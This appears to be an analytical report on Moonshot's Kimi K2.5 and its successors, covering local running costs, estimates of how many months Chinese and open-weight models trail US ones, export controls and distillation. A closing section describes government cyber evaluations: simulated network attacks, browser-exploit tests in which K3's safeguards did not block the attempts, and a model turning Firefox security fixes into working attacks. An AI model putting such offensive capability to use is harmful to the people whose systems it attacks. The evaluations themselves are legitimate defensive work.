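Cheema's setup consisted of two Mac Studios with 512 GB of memory each, and it produced 24 tokens per second. Fred Oliveira, another user Mowshowitz quoted, put its price at $22,000, or nine years of Anthropic's $200-a-month subscription. If the computers never stopped, they would produce

24 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 ≈ 757 million tokens a year

Moonshot would charge about $2,270 for that much output, so the computers would take almost ten years to pay for themselves. Someone who used them eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would get $518 worth of output a year and need more than 40 years to recover the cost.

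This calculation leaves out several costs and benefits. If the pair drew 400 watts and electricity cost 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, running it all year would add about $530. On the other hand, an API also charges for input, which makes up most of an agent's tokens, and the owner can use the computers for other work or resell them. Processing several requests at once would also increase the output, which is how hosts make K2.5 profitable, as kristianp noted in the Hacker News thread about the release. The whole model has to stay in memory however many people use it, so a host can spread that cost across its customers, while a single user at home pays all of it.

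Cheaper setups are slower. Labonne expected about 10 tokens per second from a compressed version on a computer with one 24 GB graphics card and at least 256 GB of ordinary memory. *13 posts tagged “kimi”* (Willison, 2026) reports that in March Daniel Isaac got K2.5 working at about 1.7 tokens per second on an Apple M4 Max with 128 GB, using a method that reads experts from the computer's drive as they are needed. At that speed, the 25,000 tokens that K2.5 averaged on a competition mathematics problem would take about four hours. The two Mac Studios would take 17 minutes, and Fireworks, at 283 tokens per second, would take a minute and a half.

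Mowshowitz advised against running K2.5 locally except for fun, to learn, or because of a rare and extreme need to keep everything on one's own hardware. In his view, the practical benefit of open weights is that hosts can offer a model cheaply and quickly, and running it at home gives up both. He had bought a Mac Studio to run DeepSeek R1, with a grant covering about 60% of the price, and found no practical reason to run anything on it.

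Others were more optimistic. Clément Miao accepted that such a setup could not compete on price per token but thought that the gap was closing and that a model of K2.5's quality would be good enough for 80% of uses. Mani said that 24 tokens per second would be crippling but expected better hardware and software to fix speed and cost. They may be right about the hardware, but hosts benefit from the same improvements, and newer models can need more memory than a computer has. Moonshot's K3 takes up 1.56 TB, while Cheema's two machines have roughly 1 TB of memory.

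Miao also argued that open weights allow more customization. Mowshowitz replied to this kind of argument that models change too quickly for it to matter much and that a system prompt provides almost all the customization people want. Cursor is a strong counterexample, since retraining K2.5 gained it 25 points on its own benchmark, which a prompt probably could not have achieved. But Cursor had large amounts of computing power and a product to train for, and it ran the model in data centres, so its success supports the case for open weights but not for running the model on a $22,000 desktop computer.

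Privacy is a better reason to run K2.5 locally, because the prompts stay on the user's own machines. Someone worried only about Moonshot's data policy can use another company's servers more cheaply. Cloudflare, for example, began hosting K2.5 on 19 March. The user must still trust the host, which a hospital or law firm may be unable to do.

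## How far K2.5 stood behind the US frontier

Early opinions quoted in Mowshowitz's review ranged from K2.5 being roughly equal to the best US models to its being a year behind. Artificial Analysis described it as "now closer than ever to the frontier". Eleanor Berger thought it a bigger event than "that DeepSeek moment a year ago", because it seemed to match the best proprietary models in real use as well as in benchmarks. Medo42, after trying it on problems without tools, wrote that it "feels a year behind frontier".

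Berger was referring to January 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 came close to OpenAI's reasoning model o1 on some benchmarks. R1's results shook stock markets because they suggested that a company could get near the frontier without spending as much on chips as US companies did. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Anson Ho, estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and speculates that o1 took ten times as many.

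Artificial Analysis was referring to its own index, on which K2.5 scored 47 points, four behind GPT-5.2. *Recent open weights model launches* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) puts the gap in spring 2025 at about 13 points, with DeepSeek V3 at 22 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 35. K2.5 was clearly closer, but a gap in points does not measure how long the US companies had been ahead, which was the subject of Medo42's remark.

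### How to measure a lag in months

"Lag" can mean two things, as scaling01 explains. The backward-looking lag is how long ago the US frontier was where the Chinese or open-weight model is now. The forward-looking lag is how long that model's developers will take to reach today's frontier, which has to be forecast. Published figures are usually backward-looking.

Two models rarely have the same score, so the estimated lag is normally a range. If a Chinese model scores 60 in June, and the best US models scored 58 in January and 63 in March, the US frontier passed 60 between those two releases and the lag is three to five months. An analyst can also fit a trend line to each country's best models and measure the distance between the lines, which smooths out jumps but hides sudden changes of pace.

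The answer also depends on the test. To cover many tests at once, Epoch AI combines them in its Epoch Capabilities Index, using a method from the design of school exams called item response theory. Each model has one unknown ability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The slope determines how quickly the score rises with ability. Epoch AI chooses the values that best fit all the known scores together, so a model can have an index score even if it wasn't tested on some benchmarks. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

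### K2.5's own lag

K2.5 scores 148.2 in the data Epoch AI published on 29 May 2026. xAI's Grok 4 took the lead with 147.4 on 9 July 2025, and GPT-5 overtook it with 150.0 on 7 August. K2.5 therefore came out 5.7 to 6.6 months after the US frontier passed 148.2.

The upper figure depends on a small margin. Grok 4 beat the previous leader, OpenAI's o3 from April 2025, by less than 0.2 points, and without Grok 4 the range would extend to 9.4 months. K2.5's own score has a confidence interval from 145.1 to 154.6. The low end is about the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from March 2025, ten months before K2.5, and the high end is slightly above the score of GPT-5.2 Pro, the highest scorer when K2.5 appeared. This interval probably overstates the uncertainty about the lag, because changing the benchmarks tends to move the scores of similar models together. The best single estimate is about six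 months.

By the same method, R1 had come closer to the frontier than K2.5 did. R1 scored 139.9, 3 points behind the leader, o1, which scored 142.8 and had been out for less than seven weeks. K2.5 was 6 points behind GPT-5.2 Pro. This is evidence against Berger's comparison, but it doesn't settle the question, because she judged K2.5 on a day of coding and agent work, which benchmark scores only partly measure.

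The index scores may also explain why people who compared K2.5 with Claude were so impressed. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 149.9, only 1.7 points more than K2.5, while GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were more than 5 points ahead of K2.5. Someone who compared K2.5 with Opus would have seen a much smaller gap than someone who used Gemini for mathematics.

Epoch AI also ranks the open-weight models differently from Artificial Analysis. GLM-5 overtook K2.5 on Artificial Analysis's index after fifteen days, but it scored only 146.6 on Epoch AI's. K2.5 remained the highest-scoring open-weight model on Epoch AI's index for ten weeks, until GLM-5.1 came out on 7 April. The intervals for K2.5 and GLM-5 overlap widely, so neither ranking disproves the other.

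### Epoch AI's averages

Epoch AI has also published average lags for groups of models. These averages cover different groups and periods, so they are easy to confuse.

| Group | Period | Average lag behind the best models |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months, or 7 points |
| Chinese models | From 2023 to about the end of 2025 | 7 months (between 4 and 14) |
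| Open-weight models | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 8 points |

The first row comes from Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate. The second comes from its comparison of the US and China, which found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had been American. Aigazine reported a similar lag of about seven months for Chinese open-weight models on FrontierMath in December 2025.

The first two rows cover nearly the same years, but the open-weight group includes American models, especially Meta's Llama series. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis co-written by the creator of WeirdML, found that the gap for the period before July 2024 was notably larger when only Chinese open models were counted. Since then the two groups have largely overlapped. In April 2026, the ten highest-scoring open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's index were all Chinese.

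The third row contains a puzzle, because its months and points do not match. The best score on Epoch AI's index rose from 136.7 in September 2024 to 159.4 in April 2026, or about 14 points a year. At 14 points a year, a gap of 8 points should take

8 / 14 × 12 ≈ 7 months

to close, and Epoch AI reported four.

Most of the difference comes from a lenient rule for deciding when an open-weight model has caught up. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the overall leader was not significantly better. To judge significance, it repeatedly resampled the benchmark scores and recalculated the index. The open-weight model counted as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of these recalculations, so a model that was probably worse could still pass. The gap in points has no such allowance, because Epoch AI subtracted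 one score from the other.

When Epoch AI required the open-weight model's score to be strictly higher, the average lag rose from four months to six. The remaining month or so is unsurprising because the conversion assumes steady progress, but the frontier advances unevenly.

K2.5's lag differs by more than three months depending on the rule used. The best score stayed at about 150 from August 2025 until Gemini 3 Pro raised it to 153.5 on 18 November. If K2.5's 148.2 counts as level with 150, its lag is measured from Gemini 3 Pro's release and was 2.3 months when K2.5 came out. Otherwise, the lag was 5.7 months.

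K2.5's lag also depends on the date. It was 6 points behind at its release and 9.5 points behind on 5 March, when OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro. By the strict rule, its lag had grown to eight months by early April. The figure of about six months for K2.5 is the lag on release day, while an average over several months includes the growth after release.

Epoch AI thought its estimate of a four-month gap might be too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and leading US companies do not always release their best models.

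### CAISI's tests

CAISI, the US Department of Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested K2 Thinking in November 2025. It found that K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model when it was released but was still behind leading US models, including some older ones. K2 Thinking slightly beat GPT-5 on one set of mathematics problems, 93.1% to 91.8%. It solved 40% of the hacking exercises in Cybench, while GPT-5 solved 73.5%. On SWE-bench Verified, it scored 56.2%, while Claude Opus 4, then more than five months old, scored 66.7%.

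In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it called the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. CAISI (2026) estimated that the model was about eight months behind the US frontier, because it performed much like GPT-5 from August 2025. DeepSeek's own figures suggested that it was about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. The table gives some of CAISI's results in per cent.

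| Test | Access | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Public | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | Public | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Public | 97 | 92 | 100 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | Public | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| PortBench (rewriting software in another language) | Private | 44 | 60 | 78 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (puzzles) | Semi-private | 46 | 63 | 79 |

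V4 Pro scored close to the US models on the three well-known public tests and far behind them on the two hidden ones. Secrecy can't fully explain the gap, because V4 Pro also did badly on the hacking test, which is public. DeepSeek had not reported a score for that test, so the company may have put less effort into hacking ability.

CAISI also uses item response theory, in a simpler version where only a task's difficulty varies. On its scale, 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 had 1260 points and V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were

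10^((1260 − 800)/400) ≈ 14

times as high. On a task that V4 Pro had an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

CAISI's choice of tests raises its estimate relative to Epoch AI's. Epoch AI's index includes only models with enough public benchmark scores, while CAISI fixed its list of tests before seeing the results and included two that developers could not download. CAISI also gave five fields equal weight. ARC-AGI-2 was the only test it listed for one of them, abstract reasoning, so those puzzles counted as much as three mathematics exams together. A reader who cares mainly about software might reasonably choose other weights.

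*How far behind are open models* tested the effect of secrecy more directly. For each of 17 benchmarks, it set thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time between a closed model first passing each threshold and an open model doing so. It found a lag of 4 to 6 months on the nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on the eight private ones. The difference is about what one would expect if developers trained for public tests. Faulty hosting may account for some of it, because testers who want to keep their questions secret often avoid the developer's own servers.

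K2.5 accounted for one of the longest gaps in that analysis, ten months on ARC-AGI-2. A commenter objected that K2.5 could not be ten months behind, because Grok 4 had scored higher on the test and was only six and a half months older. One of the writers replied that the method measures the time between the first closed model to reach a given score and the first open model to reach it. If closed models passed 5% in January and 10% in May, and the first open model to reach either score got 12% in November, the method would record gaps of ten months and six. The open model would be only about six months behind by then. The ten-month figure therefore measures how long open models took to pass a low threshold after closed models had, rather than how far behind K2.5 itself was.

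CAISI's chart of Chinese progress seems to include K2.5. *US vs China frontier model Elo over time*, by tomwong001, places K2.5 on the Chinese line between K2 Thinking and V4 Pro. V4 Pro was only about as good as GPT-5, so K2.5 had probably not reached GPT-5's level on CAISI's tests. That would make its lag at least 5.7 months, which agrees with the estimate from Epoch AI's index. None of these general measures shows a lag of a full year. Medo42's impression best fits the private tests, which are closest to the kind of problem Medo42 had tried.

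### Chips and export controls

The United States restricts sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, and some people took K2.5 as proof that the policy had failed. Lennart Heim, who studies computing power and AI policy, called such claims misguided because "Moonshot trained on Nvidia chips". A Chinese model trained entirely on Chinese chips would have shown that the country could manage without American ones, but K2.5 did not.

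Mowshowitz, who quoted Heim under the heading "Export Controls Are Working", conceded that the controls were not working as well as one would hope and blamed poor enforcement. Poor enforcement is to blame only if Moonshot or its suppliers broke the rules. Moonshot could also have bought chips that were legal at the time, or rented them abroad. Neither Heim nor Mowshowitz said which chips Moonshot used, how many, or how it got them. A list of Moonshot's chips with their purchase dates would settle much of the argument.

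K2.5's six-month lag doesn't show whether the export controls worked, because nobody can observe how far behind it would have been without them. Supporters of the controls can cite the lag itself, while opponents can point out that it was only six months. A lag of that length was not unusual for Chinese models, which had trailed by 4 to 14 months since 2023.

There is better evidence that Moonshot had to economize. A common rule of thumb puts the arithmetic needed for training at six operations per active parameter per token. For K2.5 that gives

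6 × 32 billion × 30 trillion ≈ 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations

which is also Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch AI's figure for GPT-5, which it labels speculative, is 6.6 × 10²⁵, about eleven times as much. If that is roughly right, Moonshot came within two points of GPT-5 half a year later with less than a tenth of the computation. These figures leave out experiments, on which AI companies spend most of their computing power.

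### How a follower keeps up

Heim thought it was more useful to find out how "fast followers" like Moonshot stayed so close. He suggested four possibilities: the spread of algorithms, distillation, misleading claims about performance, and the purchase of reinforcement-learning environments. Ho's essay examines the first two.

Algorithms spread quickly. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, and several companies had reasoning models within months of o1. But US companies can copy Chinese ideas just as easily, especially when the models are open. Copying also takes time, because even a company that understood a new method immediately would need perhaps three months for a new training run. That delay accounts for a good part of a six-month lag.

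Distillation helps the follower more than the leader. Ho estimated, from what he called patchy evidence, that it could cut the computing power needed by several times, though probably not tenfold. Given Anthropic's accusation against Moonshot, distillation plausibly explains part of K2.5's performance, but not all of it. Ho noted that a model usually also needs large-scale reinforcement learning of its own to reason well in many settings.

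Heim asked whether Moonshot might have bought training environments like those the US companies use, but offered no evidence that it had. An environment is a simulated task, such as a broken program or an imitation office system, with an automatic check of whether the model succeeded. With similar environments, Moonshot could train the same skills without designing the tasks itself.

Misleading performance claims would make a trailing model look closer to the frontier than it is. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind instead of two, which shows how large this effect can be even when the developer's individual scores are accurate. K2.5's results on ARC-AGI-2 and WeirdML suggest that Moonshot's table also made K2.5 look closer than it was.

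US companies can also make the gap look smaller by holding back finished models. Measured between the dates when training ended,

true lag = lag between releases + US delay − Chinese delay

scaling01 gives an example from after K2.5's release. Anthropic's staff had access to a model called Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it on 7 April, and even then only selected organizations could use it. The similarly capable Fable 5 followed in June. scaling01 thought that more thorough safety testing at US companies could add about a month to the gap. For K2.5 the correction is unknown, because it would require the delays for GPT-5 and for K2.5 itself.

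### K2.6 and K3

Moonshot released K2.6 on 20 April 2026 and K3 on 16 July. The table applies the method used above for K2.5 to four Moonshot models. The first three scores come from Epoch AI, and the K3 score is a preliminary estimate by scaling01.

| Model | Released | Index score | When the US frontier passed that score | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 145.6 | 25 March to 16 April 2025 | 6.7–7.4 |
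| K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | 148.2 | 9 July to 7 August 2025 | 5.7–6.6 |
| K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 151.6 | 7 October to 18 November 2025 | 5.0–6.4 |
| K3 | 16 July 2026 | 155.5 | 5 February to 5 March 2026 | 4.4–5.3 |

Moonshot's lag seems to have shrunk by about two months in the eight months between K2 Thinking and K3. This trend is only suggestive, because each score has a margin of error of several points and the estimate for K3 relies partly on Moonshot's own benchmark results. Still, K2.5 looks like one step in steady progress.

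On Artificial Analysis's index, K2.6 was three points behind the leading US models when it came out. The gap grew to six points three days later, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5. The index is an average, and the differences were larger on the hardest tests. On CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, the three best open-weight models scored 4% to 12% and GPT-5.5 scored 27%, according to Artificial Analysis.

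SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a cycle in which open models close in on one generation of closed models while the next one pulls away. Mixtral brought open models closer to GPT-4's level in December 2023, but OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o moved the frontier further ahead. DeepSeek V3 matched GPT-4o in December 2024, about seven months after GPT-4o's release. K2.5 came out nine days before Claude Opus 4.6, and the gap is unusually small when measured just after an open release and just before a closed one.

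K3 caused the public alarm that K2.5 had not. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* said the commanding US lead was "gone", citing K3's first place in one of Arena's coding rankings. Artificial Analysis (2026) placed K3 third, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and level with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

On Artificial Analysis's index, scaling01 calculated that K3 lagged by only about 1.5 months, compared with roughly five months on Epoch AI's. Artificial Analysis's index had also shown a smaller lag for K2.5. By scaling01's count, 58% of that index consists of agent tasks and short coding problems, skills on which Chinese companies have concentrated. scaling01 therefore treats it as a measure of everyday usefulness and prefers Epoch AI's index for general ability. By that reading, K2.5 had come close to the US frontier for much practical work, as Artificial Analysis and Berger said,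 but was further behind on harder and less familiar problems, as the longer estimates indicated.

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly three times as many as K2.5, so part of its progress came from size. Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens for K3, up from $3 for K2.5, which removes much of the price advantage that had attracted people to the earlier model.

### The gap in hacking skills

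Governments worry most about the lag in skills that could do serious damage. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May 2026 that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) treated K3's arrival ten weeks after that estimate as a sign of how quickly a US lead could shrink. But the benchmarks on which K3 had impressed people did not measure hacking.

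A week after K3's release, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), in which K3 performed well below the leading US models. One test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, and the most capable US models reached step 28.5. In another test, the models had to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. The best US models gained full control, the most serious outcome, in 20 cases on average, and K3 in none.

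The assessment does not convert these results into a lag in months. The second test alone determined K3's overall cyber score. K3 completed the network attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not block the attempts. The simulated network had no defenders, so attacking a real one would be harder.

In summer 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, two open-weight rivals of K3, were 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models from January to September 2025. K2.5 was released after the 2025 models but before these two. The institute warned that the result did not show whether open-weight models would repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

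CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was similar in general ability to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. That is a lag of about six months, two months shorter than DeepSeek V4 Pro's. But CAISI no longer tested on ARC-AGI-2, one of DeepSeek's weak points, and GLM-5.2 did no better than DeepSeek on the private PortBench. Some of the apparent progress may come from the change of tests.

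In autumn 2026 the gap was about as large as when K2.5 appeared. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists a lag of 6 to 7 months in cyber capabilities on 16 October, with GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model. It also lists a lag of about 7 months on a test of furniture assembly from photographs on 23 September. Open-weight models could still be dangerous despite this lag. Later in October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the updates.
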